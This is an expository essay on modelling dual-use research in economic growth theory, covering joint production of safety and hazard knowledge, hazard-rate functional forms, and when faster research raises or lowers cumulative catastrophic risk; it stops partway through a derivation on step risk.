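# Research that produces both safety and danger in economic growth models

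## One research input, two kinds of knowledge

Research on how viruses spread helps protect people from pandemics but can also make them easier to cause. Suppose a laboratory works out which mutations let a bird flu virus pass through the air between mammals. Health agencies then know which strains to watch for in poultry, and vaccine makers know what to prepare for. Anyone who wants to build such a virus can read the same list of mutations.

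Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a cost-benefit study of faster science, cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that would-be makers of biological weapons have struggled mainly with the biological research itself. For nuclear terrorists, by contrast, access to materials was a main obstacle. If biological research is the main obstacle for attackers, published research helps them overcome it.

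Interpretability research in artificial intelligence tries to work out what a neural network is computing internally. A developer who understands this has a better chance of finding a dangerous flaw before release, and may also see how to make the next model more capable, though researchers disagree about how much that happens.

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) that society could not keep the good techniques and suppress the bad ones. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together, he wrote, that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." He thought the sciences were so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would stop the dangerous parts. For example, the insights behind the most constructive climate-control schemes would also serve climatic warfare. His evidence was military secrecy,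 which he judged had kept classified science apart from open science for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade.

Von Neumann was well placed to make this judgement, but he offered no data for it. He also allowed that protective and dangerous technologies could be separated for a few years, but he thought this was too short to be useful because a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last. Clancy is less sure that a few years is still too short. If AI may soon transform society, having protective technologies several years ahead of dangerous ones could be very valuable.

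### Knowledge as a stock

Economists already have a tool for this kind of problem, the growth model, which is a small set of equations that describe how an economy changes over time. Given the number of people, how they divide their time between making things and doing research, and the technology they already have, the equations give the state of the economy at each later moment. In the models relevant here, growth comes from people creating ideas.

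A knowledge stock, usually written A, is the accumulated total of usable ideas. Applying an idea does not use it up, so a thousand laboratories can apply the same finding at once. In the standard equations, the stock can therefore grow but not shrink, an assumption that matters once some of the knowledge is dangerous.

The inflow depends on research effort R, which one can think of as the number of researchers. A common form is

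dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ

where dA/dt is the rate at which the stock grows. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work: if λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers find ideas only twice as fast. The exponent φ (phi) captures the effect of what people already know. A positive φ means that old ideas help in finding new ones, and a negative φ means that researchers have already picked the easy ideas. Finding new ideas can take a lot of extra effort. The economist Charles Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, an annotated list of his work, gives the example of computer chips. By around 2020, doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

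### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

To connect knowledge with survival, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) measure danger by the hazard rate in *Existential Risk and Growth*. This is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. They use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, but the same arithmetic applies to any disaster that can happen only once. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk, X. The probability of never suffering the catastrophe is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

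The exponential comes from multiplying yearly survival probabilities. To survive a century, humanity has to survive every year in it, each with a probability slightly below one. The product of these probabilities is very close to e^(−X).

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2% a year for a century. Cumulative risk is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, and the chance of surviving the century is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The chance of catastrophe is about 18% rather than 20% because a civilization that ends in year 30 faces no risk in later years. If the hazard rate then halves with each new century, cumulative risk approaches 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. If the rate instead stays at 0.2% forever, cumulative risk grows without limit and that chance falls to zero.

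"For good" covers only disasters that people cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude natural disasters, citing an estimate that their hazard rate is below one in 870,000 per year. At that rate, they would add little more than 0.0001 to X over a century.

Dangers also differ in how they depend on time. A state risk builds up the longer a society stays in a given condition, such as a level of technology. As long as nobody can deflect asteroids, each year adds to the chance of a large impact. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition. The usual example is the creation of very powerful AI, since a society that delays this transition by thirty years still has to go through it. The distinction appears to originate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion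 site.

A state risk of 0.1% a year adds 0.05 to X over fifty years and 0.1 over a hundred. A step with a 5% chance of disaster adds about 0.05 however long the step takes, at least in the pure case. Real technologies can carry both kinds of risk, and the proportion is often unclear.

### Separate production and joint production

In the best-known growth models of safety, separate groups of researchers produce each kind of knowledge. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, divides technology into the kind that raises consumption and the kind that saves lives, such as vaccines and safer highways, and society chooses how much of each to develop. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applies this division to the survival of humanity rather than individual deaths. In his model, the hazard rate rises with total consumption and falls with the total output of safety goods, such as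 laboratory containment and nuclear non-proliferation treaties. The 2019 paper is an early draft that economists usually cite in its 2020 version, and the later joint paper with Trammell has the same title but a different model.

Write A for consumption technology and B for safety technology, with R_A and R_B for the scientists working on each. Then

dA/dt = R_A^λ · A^φ

dB/dt = R_B^λ · B^φ

and R_A and R_B together cannot exceed the total number of scientists. When a scientist moves from consumption to safety, B grows faster and A grows more slowly. Safety knowledge therefore has a price, in consumption goods that nobody gets round to inventing, but it carries no danger of its own. No safety researcher in this model ever publishes a finding that helps an attacker. That seems about right for better locks on nuclear weapons. It is a poor description of the bird flu laboratory.

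For the laboratory one needs joint production, in which one research input adds to both kinds of knowledge at once. Let S be the protective stock, the accumulated knowledge that lowers the hazard rate, also called safety knowledge. Let D be the hazard stock, the accumulated knowledge that raises it, which in AI usually means capability. The simplest equations are

dS/dt = σR

dD/dt = ηR

σ (sigma) is the safety knowledge that one unit of research effort adds per year, and η (eta) is the hazard knowledge that the same unit adds. When both are positive, nobody can raise S without also raising D. The yield ratio of the research is σ/η.

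If σ = 3 and η = 1, a hundred researchers working for ten years add 3,000 units to the protective stock and 1,000 to the hazard stock. The units are arbitrary, which is a weakness, because safety knowledge has no natural unit. It is also hard to estimate σ and η for an actual research programme.

Jones's earlier model, in *The Costs of Economic Growth*, a 2008 draft of the paper that became *Life and Growth*, was closer to joint production. Every new idea in it has a danger level, which is high for nuclear weapons or lead paint and low for most other things. Researchers see the danger level as soon as they make the discovery, and they finish developing only the ideas whose danger level falls below a cutoff. A stricter cutoff means fewer deaths and, for a long while, slower growth. Each discovery thus yields both a benefit and a danger, but the benefit is consumption rather than protection.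 Researchers can also drop a bad idea at no risk to anyone, which is not possible when the finding itself is dangerous. Jones replaced this model with a new one in 2011.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simplify further by describing the whole state of technology with a single number. At a given level, many people may be able to engineer pathogens, but it may also be possible to detect new diseases and develop vaccines quickly. As the number rises, the dangerous and protective abilities change together, and the hazard rate goes up or down depending on the balance between them.

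### Speed and direction

What a decision-maker can do about jointly produced knowledge depends on what he or she controls. Economists call this imagined decision-maker the planner. Dividing the equation for S by the equation for D gives

dS/dD = σ/η

and R has dropped out. More research effort does not change how much safety knowledge comes with each unit of hazard knowledge. In the example above, two hundred researchers would add the same 3,000 and 1,000 units in five years instead of ten. So a planner who controls only R faces a question of speed. The term for going faster in this sense is acceleration: passing through the same sequence of technology levels in less time. (R also drops out of the more realistic equations with λ in them, provided λ is the same for both stocks. If extra researchers sped up one kind of knowledge more than the other, a change of speed would also be a change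 of direction.)

Clancy describes a philanthropist in nearly this position, who pays for work that makes science as a whole more effective, such as randomized trials of how government agencies award grants, or the systematic replication of important findings. Such grants speed up vaccines and may also bring forward the discovery that lets individuals engineer a powerful bioweapon. Clancy adds that the timing could matter even if the vaccines and the weapon arrive together, because an AI revolution outside the universities might produce a defence against such weapons at a date the grants don't affect. The grants would then bring forward the weapon but not the defence.

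Going slowly has dangers too. Stagnation cannot be perfectly safe if some risky technology already exists, yet a growing literature treats it that way, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the equations for S and D, setting R to zero stops both stocks from growing but does not reduce D, and any state risk from existing knowledge keeps accumulating.

A planner who can choose between projects has more options, because projects differ in their σ and η. If fifty researchers do work with σ = 3 and η = 1, and another fifty do work with σ = 1 and η = 3, both stocks grow by 200 units a year. If all hundred do the safer work instead, S grows by 300 a year and D by 100, with the same total effort. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this kind of choice often exists in practice. They think that supporting vaccine technology while discouraging technologies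 that help people engineer pathogens may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research.

Separate production is one extreme of this choice, where some projects have η = 0 and others have σ = 0. The strongest version of von Neumann's claim is the opposite extreme, where useful and harmful knowledge end up arriving together whatever anyone funds, and the planner can choose only the speed. Most fields probably lie somewhere in between, and the planner may be able to control the direction of research for years, but not forever.

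Two questions remain. Should the world speed up or slow down research that adds to both stocks? And should a funder or laboratory that can choose its projects maximize safety knowledge per unit of hazard knowledge, or aim for a fixed amount of safety knowledge before the hazard stock reaches a dangerous level?

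## How the two stocks combine into a hazard rate

The equations for S and D give the size of each stock. Calculating the chance of a catastrophe also requires a rule that turns the two stocks into a hazard rate. There are at least three candidate rules, and the same research can lower the hazard rate under one and raise it under another.

### The power form

The first rule multiplies powers of the two stocks:

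hazard rate = c · D^ε · S^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and ε (epsilon) and β (beta) are positive numbers. The hazard rate rises by about ε% if D grows by 1%, and falls by about β% if S grows by 1%. These percentages stay the same however large the stocks are. This assumption simplifies the algebra but may well be false.

The rule comes from Aschenbrenner's early draft, which gives it as δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β), where δ is the hazard rate, δ̄ is a constant, C is total consumption and H is safety goods. Replacing C and H with stocks of knowledge changes the meaning somewhat, because in the original an idea does harm only once people use it to produce something. Readers argued about this when Aschenbrenner asked for comments on the draft in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. One defended the original on the grounds that understanding synthetic biology hurts nobody, but many laboratories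 producing exotic organisms might. The same reader thought AI could be different, because once people know how to build a dangerous system, it may not matter whether they build one or a hundred. The bird flu mutations look more like the AI case.

If both stocks grow by a factor of m, the hazard rate changes by a factor of m^(ε−β), so the difference ε − β measures the scale effect. With ε = 1 and β = 1.5, doubling both stocks lowers the hazard rate by about 29% (2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71). With ε = 1.5 and β = 1, it raises the hazard rate by about 41% (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). If the exponents are equal, the hazard rate depends only on the ratio of D to S, so doubling both stocks leaves it unchanged.

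People often assume the equal case without noticing. Aschenbrenner finds it in earlier economic models of catastrophe, where a society can avert a given disaster by giving up a constant fraction of its output forever. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find it in military theory. A common definition of the offence-defence balance implies that if $3 million of attacking forces just beats $1 million of defences, then $6 million just beats $2 million. Their counterexample is a country building a wall along its border. Attackers can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along all of it is worth much more than twice as much.

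Aschenbrenner first considers a growing economy in which society always assigns the same fractions of its workers and scientists to safety. If β > ε, the hazard rate falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has some chance of never suffering the catastrophe. If β = ε, the hazard rate settles at a positive constant, and the catastrophe eventually happens. If β < ε, the hazard rate grows without limit.

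Society can improve on the last case by moving people into safety work. When ε is only moderately larger than β, this can reduce the hazard rate to zero in the long run if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. If it falls more slowly, the hazard rate levels off above zero and the catastrophe still happens eventually.

"Moderately" has an exact meaning here:

(ε − β)/β < αλ/(1 − φ)

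The right-hand side is the long-run growth in output per person that comes with each 1% of population growth. It combines λ and φ from the research equation with α, which measures how strongly ideas raise output. If the population grows at a rate n and consumption per person stays fixed, the larger scale of the economy raises the hazard rate by (ε − β)n a year. Progress in safety technology can lower it by at most β · αλ/(1 − φ) · n a year, even with nearly everyone working on safety. If the increase exceeds this maximum reduction, society can prevent an eventual catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink until life is no longer worth living.

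The draft takes a range of 0.5 to 2 for αλ/(1 − φ) from earlier research. When ε = 1.5 and β = 1, doubling both stocks raises the hazard rate by 41%, and the left-hand side is 0.5. This case is therefore manageable over most of the range and exactly on the boundary at its lower end. Aschenbrenner thought the moderate case was the most likely but found the hopeless case "surprisingly possible".

### Risk that rises and then falls

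The scale effect applies when both stocks grow in the same proportion. Under joint production they usually grow in different proportions, because one unit of research may double a small stock and barely change a large one. The hazard rate can therefore rise and then fall even if nobody changes policy or spending.

Let K be accumulated research, and let each unit of it add one unit to each stock. Start with D = 1 and S = 10, so that D = 1 + K and S = 10 + K. This could be a field like medicine, with a long record of protective work and a new ability to do harm. With ε = 1 and β = 2,

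hazard rate = c · (1 + K) / (10 + K)²

To find the peak, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to K:

d ln(hazard rate)/dK = ε/(1 + K) − β/(10 + K)

The hazard rate stops rising when this is zero, which happens when β(1 + K) = ε(10 + K). Here that means 2 + 2K = 10 + K, so the hazard rate peaks at K = 8.

The hazard rate starts at 0.01c, peaks at about 0.028c when K = 8, and returns to 0.01c only at K = 80. The first unit of research adds 100% to the hazard stock D and 10% to the protective stock S, and a β of 2 is too small to offset that difference. At K = 8, the next unit adds about 11% to D and 5.6% to S, and the two effects cancel. After that, the protective effect is larger. The yield ratio is 1 throughout, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether a piece of research lowers the hazard rate.

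For any starting stocks D₀ and S₀, the peak is at

K = (εS₀ − βD₀)/(β − ε)

provided that β > ε and that S₀/D₀ is greater than β/ε. The opposite pattern is possible too. If D starts at 10 and S at 1, with ε = 2 and β = 1, the hazard rate falls until K = 8 and then rises for good. In both cases, anyone who extrapolated from the early years would get the long run wrong.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws produces a rise and fall through a different mechanism. Attackers and defenders independently search a program with N flaws, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. If each side finds k flaws, attackers will have k(N − k)/N usable ones on average. With N = 10, that is 0.9 when each side has found one flaw, 2.5 at five, and zero at ten. A better search tool that both sides can use is a clear case of joint production, and in this model it helps attackers first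 and defenders later. The later benefit to defenders depends on the number of flaws being limited. If programmers introduce new flaws faster than defenders find them, defenders may never catch up.

Missile defence has no such turning point. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4% of missiles get through, so doubling both arsenals doubles the number that get through, the same scale effect as ε − β = 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could escape this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

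### The exponential form

The second rule is

hazard rate = h(D) · e^(−S)

where h(D) is the hazard rate that the dangerous knowledge would produce if there were no protective knowledge. Each unit of S cuts the hazard rate by the same fraction, about 63%. One can picture a series of independent safeguards, each of which stops the same share of whatever got past the others. Under the power form with β = 1, halving the hazard rate means doubling S, so each halving takes twice as much new knowledge as the one before. Under the exponential form every halving takes 0.69 units.

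Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a version of this rule with a floor. His baseline is a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction in a single event about ten years away, and spending can lower that to no less than 0.5%. Spending one year's GDP on mitigation halves the removable part, which leaves a total risk of 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers the total to 0.625%. The input in his model is spending rather than accumulated knowledge, and the risk is a one-time risk rather than a rate per year, but the curve has the same shape. A floor seems sensible for any danger that protective work can only partly remove.

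In the exponential form, the effect of scaling up both stocks depends on the size of the protective stock, S. If h(D) is proportional to D, doubling both stocks multiplies the hazard rate by 2e^(−S), which is a rise of 21% when S starts at 0.5 and a fall of 73% when S starts at 2. A large enough S outweighs the effect of D, but this depends on h(D) growing slowly. If h(D) grows like e^D, the hazard rate depends on D − S and keeps rising for as long as research adds more to D than to S.

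Since S^(−β) equals e^(−β ln S), the power form becomes the exponential form if protective knowledge is measured as β ln S instead of S. The units are arbitrary, so neither measure is more correct. The substantive difference is in how much later research reduces risk. The exponential form, combined with a constant σ, implies that the thousandth project cuts the remaining risk by as large a fraction as the tenth did. The power form implies that it cuts the risk by a much smaller fraction.

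### The threshold form

Under the third rule, each stock has a required amount, S* for S and D* for D. The danger is over if S reaches S* first, and the catastrophe happens if D reaches D* first. Gooen and Shovelain use a threshold model of this kind for AI research.

The hundred researchers add 300 units a year to S and 100 to D. If both stocks start at zero, S* is 6,000 and D* is 3,000, then S reaches its threshold in 20 years and D in 30, so the outcome is safe. If S* were 10,000, S would need about 33 years, and the outcome would be catastrophe even though S would be at 9,000 when D reached its threshold. Under this rule, coming close to S* gives no protection, and safety knowledge beyond S* adds none.

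A reader put to Aschenbrenner two arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, that fit this form well. Wei Dai had argued that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less of the effort, so slower growth would leave more time to address the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people, which means that λ is larger for D than for S. Suppose that λ is 1 for D and 0.5 for S, and that the number of researchers quadruples. The 30 years for D shrink to 7.5 and the 20 years for S only to 10, so a safe outcome turns into a catastrophe. Another reader replied to the first argument that total safety effort matters more than the number of years, and that a poor and reckless society might waste the extra time.

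### Which form fits, and how one could tell

The threshold form makes most sense for a danger that one event settles, such as the first very powerful AI. It fits pandemics poorly, because a country can be half prepared and get half the benefit. Garfinkel and Dafoe object to all-or-nothing outcomes in military theory for a similar reason, since cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure succeed to different degrees and with some probability. The power form is a reasonable first guess for a danger that has many separate sources and never quite goes away. The exponential form suits layers of protection that fail independently. That condition is hard to meet, because one corrupt official or one power cut can disable several layers together.

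Under both the power form and the exponential form, the hazard rate stays the same if research stops. One commenter on Aschenbrenner's post expected it to fall sharply instead, because nobody would be inventing new dangers, and guessed that existential risk over the next century would drop from about 19% to between 0.3% and 4%. Another pointed out that most of the 19% comes from technologies that don't exist yet. This commenter guessed that if the present hazard rate is 1% per century, most of it comes from things like existing nuclear weapons, so stopping research would only lower it to about 0.8%. Neither guess is based on data, but if new experiments cause most of the danger, a hazard rate that depends only on the two stocks omits the main source of risk.

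Within the power form, the practical problem is to find out whether ε is larger than β. Aschenbrenner tries to read the answer from history. His formula is equivalent to

δ = δ̄ · C^(ε−β) · (H/C)^(−β)

Consumption grew manyfold over the past century. He argues that the risk of catastrophe did too, because nuclear winter and engineered pandemics became possible. If safety goods did not shrink relative to consumption, the last factor cannot have raised the hazard rate, so the rise must have come from C^(ε−β), which requires ε > β. He had no good data on safety spending, but he believed that efforts against such catastrophes were close to zero a century or two ago and have grown since.

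It is hard to know whether H/C fell, because people pay for much of their protection with other aims in mind. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the relevant figure is probably far higher, since the estimate leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation, and many safety measures are also meant to prevent smaller disasters. If the same was true of hospitals and quarantines two centuries ago, protection may have shrunk relative to danger even while deliberate safety spending grew. That is what happens in the example with the peak at K = 8, where the hazard rate nearly triples although β is twice ε. So the same century of rising risk is compatible with a scale effect of either sign.

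Joint production makes the exponents harder to estimate. If S is always three times D, even a perfect record of the hazard rate can identify only the difference ε − β. Separating the two exponents requires episodes in which one stock changed without the other, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945 or the introduction of better locks for them. It also requires an outcome that happens often enough to count, perhaps laboratory infections or nuclear false alarms, and the assumption that the exponents for small accidents also apply to the largest ones.

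Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their one rough number for the effect of safety spending from Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut that decade's existential risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That would reduce the risk by at least 5% for about 0.06% of the world's consumption. In the later model, the hazard rate depends on the share of potential consumption that society keeps, and these figures imply an exponent of at least 87 on that share. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this does not show that the exponent is constant. If it were, giving up 1% of consumption would cut the risk by 58%, and giving up 5% would cut it by almost 99%, which is hard to believe. The first few hundred billion dollars would probably buy unusually effective measures, so an exponent measured today would not hold for a much larger protective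 stock.

Evidence may be easiest to get for software, because researchers can check how often two parties find the same flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the best analysis available in 2019 suggested, though not conclusively, that this was rare. That would put software on the rising part of the curve, where better search tools help attackers more than defenders. If both sides come to rely on similar tools and find the same flaws more often, the advantage shifts towards defenders.

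## When faster research lowers cumulative risk, and when it raises it

The case for or against faster research depends on cumulative risk, X, rather than on the hazard rate in any one year. Faster research may raise the hazard rate for a decade and still lower X, making it more likely that the catastrophe never happens.

### Adding up risk by level

Suppose first that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so that all the risk is state risk. Technology passes through four levels, and the danger ends after the fourth. The world spends either 20 years at each level or 10.

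| Level | Hazard rate per year | Risk added in 20 years | Risk added in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Total (X) | | 0.13 | 0.065 |

The chance of survival is e^(−0.13), or about 88%, at the slower pace and e^(−0.065), or about 94%, at the faster one. The faster pace is safer overall because the world spends half as long at each level, which halves the risk accumulated there. It does raise the risk during the second decade, because the hazard rate triples after ten years instead of twenty.

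Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this works for any hazard curve. Let A be the level of technology, h(A) the hazard rate at that level, and v the speed dA/dt at which technology is rising when it gets there. Crossing a small stretch dA takes dA/v years, and each of those years adds h(A) to cumulative risk. Adding up the stretches gives

X = ∫ h(A)/v dA

where the integral runs from today's level upwards. Speed appears only in the denominator. Going faster through any stretch therefore lowers the risk from that stretch and leaves the rest alone, even where h(A) is rising steeply.

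If cumulative risk is finite, every acceleration lowers it. If it is infinite, a temporary acceleration subtracts only a finite amount, so catastrophe remains certain. A permanent acceleration also shortens every later period, which can make an infinite total finite. But permanent accelerations may be rare. Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that if a breakthrough would have come later anyway, making it now only puts the world ahead by a fixed amount of time. He thinks this was probably true of agriculture, which people invented independently in at least five places.

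The gains from a temporary acceleration are modest. In a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year and rising by 2% a year, and the chance of surviving from here on is about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years lowers X by about 0.011 and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Ord thinks that bringing all progress forward by one year might take roughly a year's work from everyone alive, and that realistic projects would gain days. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, gaining one day would lower X by less than 0.000003.

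A leap can also raise cumulative risk if a long standstill follows it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a world whose technology hardly advances for 99 years and then starts to grow. Suppose a burst of research just before the standstill raises the hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.2% a year. The world then spends a century at the higher rate, which adds about 0.1 to X, and saves only a little time once growth resumes. This is consistent with the formula, because the burst moves the world quickly through one range of technology but leaves it stopped at a level it would otherwise have passed at full speed.

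### Joint production in the same formula

The result carries over to research that adds to both stocks. If every unit of research adds σ to the protective stock and η to the hazard stock, and the existing stocks are in the same proportion, then S = (σ/η)·D at all times. Putting this into the power form gives

hazard rate = c · (σ/η)^(−β) · D^(ε−β)

The hazard rate now depends only on D, which can replace A. The yield ratio σ/η sets the height of the hazard curve. With β = 1.5, doubling the ratio lowers the hazard rate by about 65% at every level of D. But the ratio doesn't affect whether acceleration raises or lowers cumulative risk, because speed is still in the denominator of the expression for that risk.

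This holds even when the yield ratio is terrible, because the model offers no way to avoid the research. The world will go through every level of D in any case, and the worse the levels are, the more it gains by spending less time at each. A planner who could refuse the research, or replace it with something safer, would be choosing the direction of research rather than its speed.

If the existing stocks are in some other proportion, as in the example where the hazard rate peaked at K = 8, the yield ratio affects both the position and the height of the peak. But accumulated research K still determines both stocks, so the hazard rate depends only on K and the same argument applies.

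### When cumulative risk is finite

A temporary acceleration helps only if X is finite, since otherwise there is nothing for it to save. When β > ε, doubling both stocks lowers the hazard rate.

Suppose both stocks grow at a constant rate g. The hazard rate then falls at the rate g·n, and adding it up over all future time gives

X = initial hazard rate / (g·n)

If the hazard rate is 1% a year today, n is 0.5 and the stocks grow by 4% a year, the hazard rate halves in about 35 years, X = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 and the chance of survival is about 61%. If the stocks grow by 8% a year, the hazard rate halves in about 17 years, X is 0.25 and the chance of survival is 78%. If n is zero or negative, X is infinite at any growth rate.

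Changing the direction of research could lower cumulative risk as much as doubling its pace. If growth in D stays at 4% a year, with ε = 1 and β = 1.5, but all future research adds twice as much safety knowledge per unit of hazard knowledge, X is again 0.25 and the chance of survival is again 78%. A planner who could control both would therefore want to know whether doubling the pace of research or doubling this ratio costs less.

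Exponential growth is an optimistic assumption. If the stocks instead grow like t^m, the hazard rate falls like t^(−mn), and X is finite only if m·n is greater than 1. The boundary is at 1 because a hazard rate that falls like 1/t adds as much risk between years 100 and 1,000 as between years 10 and 100, and as much again by year 10,000, so X grows without limit.

In the example with the peak at K = 8, n was 1, so m·n is exactly 1 if a steady number of researchers each add a steady amount. The hazard rate rises, peaks and declines towards zero, but the catastrophe is still certain to happen eventually. A falling hazard rate is therefore weaker evidence of long-run safety than it seems. If the research effort grows instead, X can be finite.

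The number of researchers matters for the same reason. In the standard equation dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ, a constant R makes knowledge grow roughly like t^(1/(1−φ)) if φ is below 1. With n = 0.5, survival then requires φ to be above 0.5, which means that old ideas must help a good deal in finding new ones. One commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* guessed that removing population growth from Aschenbrenner's earlier model would not change its long-term conclusions much. The commenter thought the conclusions depended on safety research lowering risk exponentially and fast enough, but had not checked. Under the power form, the guess looks too optimistic, because without a growing population knowledge may itself stop growing exponentially.

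None of this is a reason to believe that n is positive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit the philosopher David Thorstad with pointing out how little anyone has done to defend the idea that today's danger is temporary. They accept that if progress has so far made the world more dangerous, then under their basic model, people who want to reduce the risk would have to speed up progress on the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. Their main answer is that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety, but the model discussed here does not include that choice.

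### Why permanent stagnation is fatal

If research stops permanently while the hazard rate is above zero, cumulative risk grows without limit, however low the rate. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving is 37% over 1,000 years, 0.7% over 5,000 years and about 0.005% over 10,000 years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but the world would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrializations again. If the shock kept recurring, one of these repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

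The argument is correct, but it is about stopping forever. A thirty-year pause at 0.1% a year adds 0.03 to X, which lowers the chance of survival by about 3% of what it would otherwise be. A good use of the thirty years could outweigh that loss. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the December 2025 version of the paper, mistakenly treats the argument as a case against pausing in general.

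Stagnation also looks better to someone who cares only about the next few thousand years. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, another forum post, had AGI in mind and imagined a world still at the foot of a "risk mountain". The commenter suspected that the case for growth would fail if the peak was high enough. Suppose the crossing is quick and adds 3 to X, so that 5% of such worlds survive it. A world that instead stops growing, with a constant risk of 0.1% a year, is more likely to still exist at any point in the first 3,000 years, so the commenter is right about horizons shorter than that. After that, the growing world is permanently more likely to still exist, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about an unlimited horizon.

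The calculation also assumes that a society without technical progress would stay as it is. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, calls this assumption a mistake. The post adds that standing still is not always more dangerous than progress, so people still have to compare the two risks.

### Ending later and ending never

Cumulative risk is the probability that the catastrophe ever happens. If X is infinite, the catastrophe happens no matter how fast research proceeds, but people may still care a great deal about when it happens.

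Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, imagines a burst of progress that puts everything in civilization a year ahead, from science to moral norms. If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, the burst removes a year at today's quality of life and adds one at the final quality, which may be much higher. If the burst also brings the end forward by a year, humanity loses a year. This would happen if some future invention inevitably led to extinction soon after its discovery.

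Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of end is more likely, and he says he is not arguing against progress. He notes that if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that the end date is fixed is enough to make advancing progress good in expectation. He complains that historians and economists who praise progress rarely ask the question.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result belongs to a third case, which Ord mentions in a note. Here the burst brings forward the hazard curve, and the world skips the risk of the year that it skips. One can work out when that is worthwhile. Let v₀ be the value of a present year, h the present hazard rate, and W the expected value of the whole future, allowing for the risk of losing it. Skipping a year costs v₀. It also removes a chance h of losing everything that follows, which is worth about h·W. Advancing progress is therefore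 good if

W > v₀/h

The burst of research helps if the future is worth more than it would be if today's quality of life and hazard rate both continued until the catastrophe. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the future has to be worth more than a thousand years at today's quality of life.

If quality of life stays the same and the hazard rate only rises, W falls short and the burst shortens history without any benefit. The formula for X shows no change because X is infinite both before and after the burst. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that when a catastrophe is certain, acceleration can lower civilization's life expectancy. This weakens the argument, which their result might seem to support, that acceleration is always a safe bet because it either helps or does nothing.

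### Danger from the steps themselves

The formula so far leaves out step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of a laboratory at the frontier of virology, and the building of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. To include such dangers, they let the hazard rate rise with speed:

hazard rate = f(A) · v^ζ

Here f(A) is the danger of developing technology at level A, and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. Dividing by v, as before, gives

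X = ∫ f(A) · v^(ζ−1) dA

and the effect of acceleration now depends on whether ζ is above or below 1. The effect of doubling the speed everywhere is as follows.

| ζ | Hazard rate at each level | Cumulative risk X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | unchanged | halves |
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | falls by 29% |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 2 | quadruples | doubles |

When ζ is 1, the risk from each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way. Jones's model of technology as Russian roulette and his 2024 model of AI risk both work this way. ζ would be above 1 if experiments were more dangerous when done together, for instance because laboratories ran short of trained staff or started new projects before learning from the last accident. It would be below 1 if doing many experiments at once somehow carried less danger per discovery.

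With pure step risk and ζ = 1, slowing research delays the risk without lowering the cumulative total, but stopping permanently avoids the risk from all later steps.

Now suppose that both kinds of risk are present, and that at a given level the hazard rate is a + b·v^ζ, where a is the state risk and b·v^ζ the step risk. The risk per unit of technology is then

a/v + b·v^(ζ−1)

The first term falls as speed rises, since the world spends less time exposed. If ζ is 1 or less, the second term doesn't rise with speed, so faster is always safer. If ζ is above 1, the second term rises and there is a best speed. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

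−a/v² + (ζ − 1)·b·v^(ζ−2) = 0

and multiplying through by v² gives

b·v^ζ = a/(ζ − 1)

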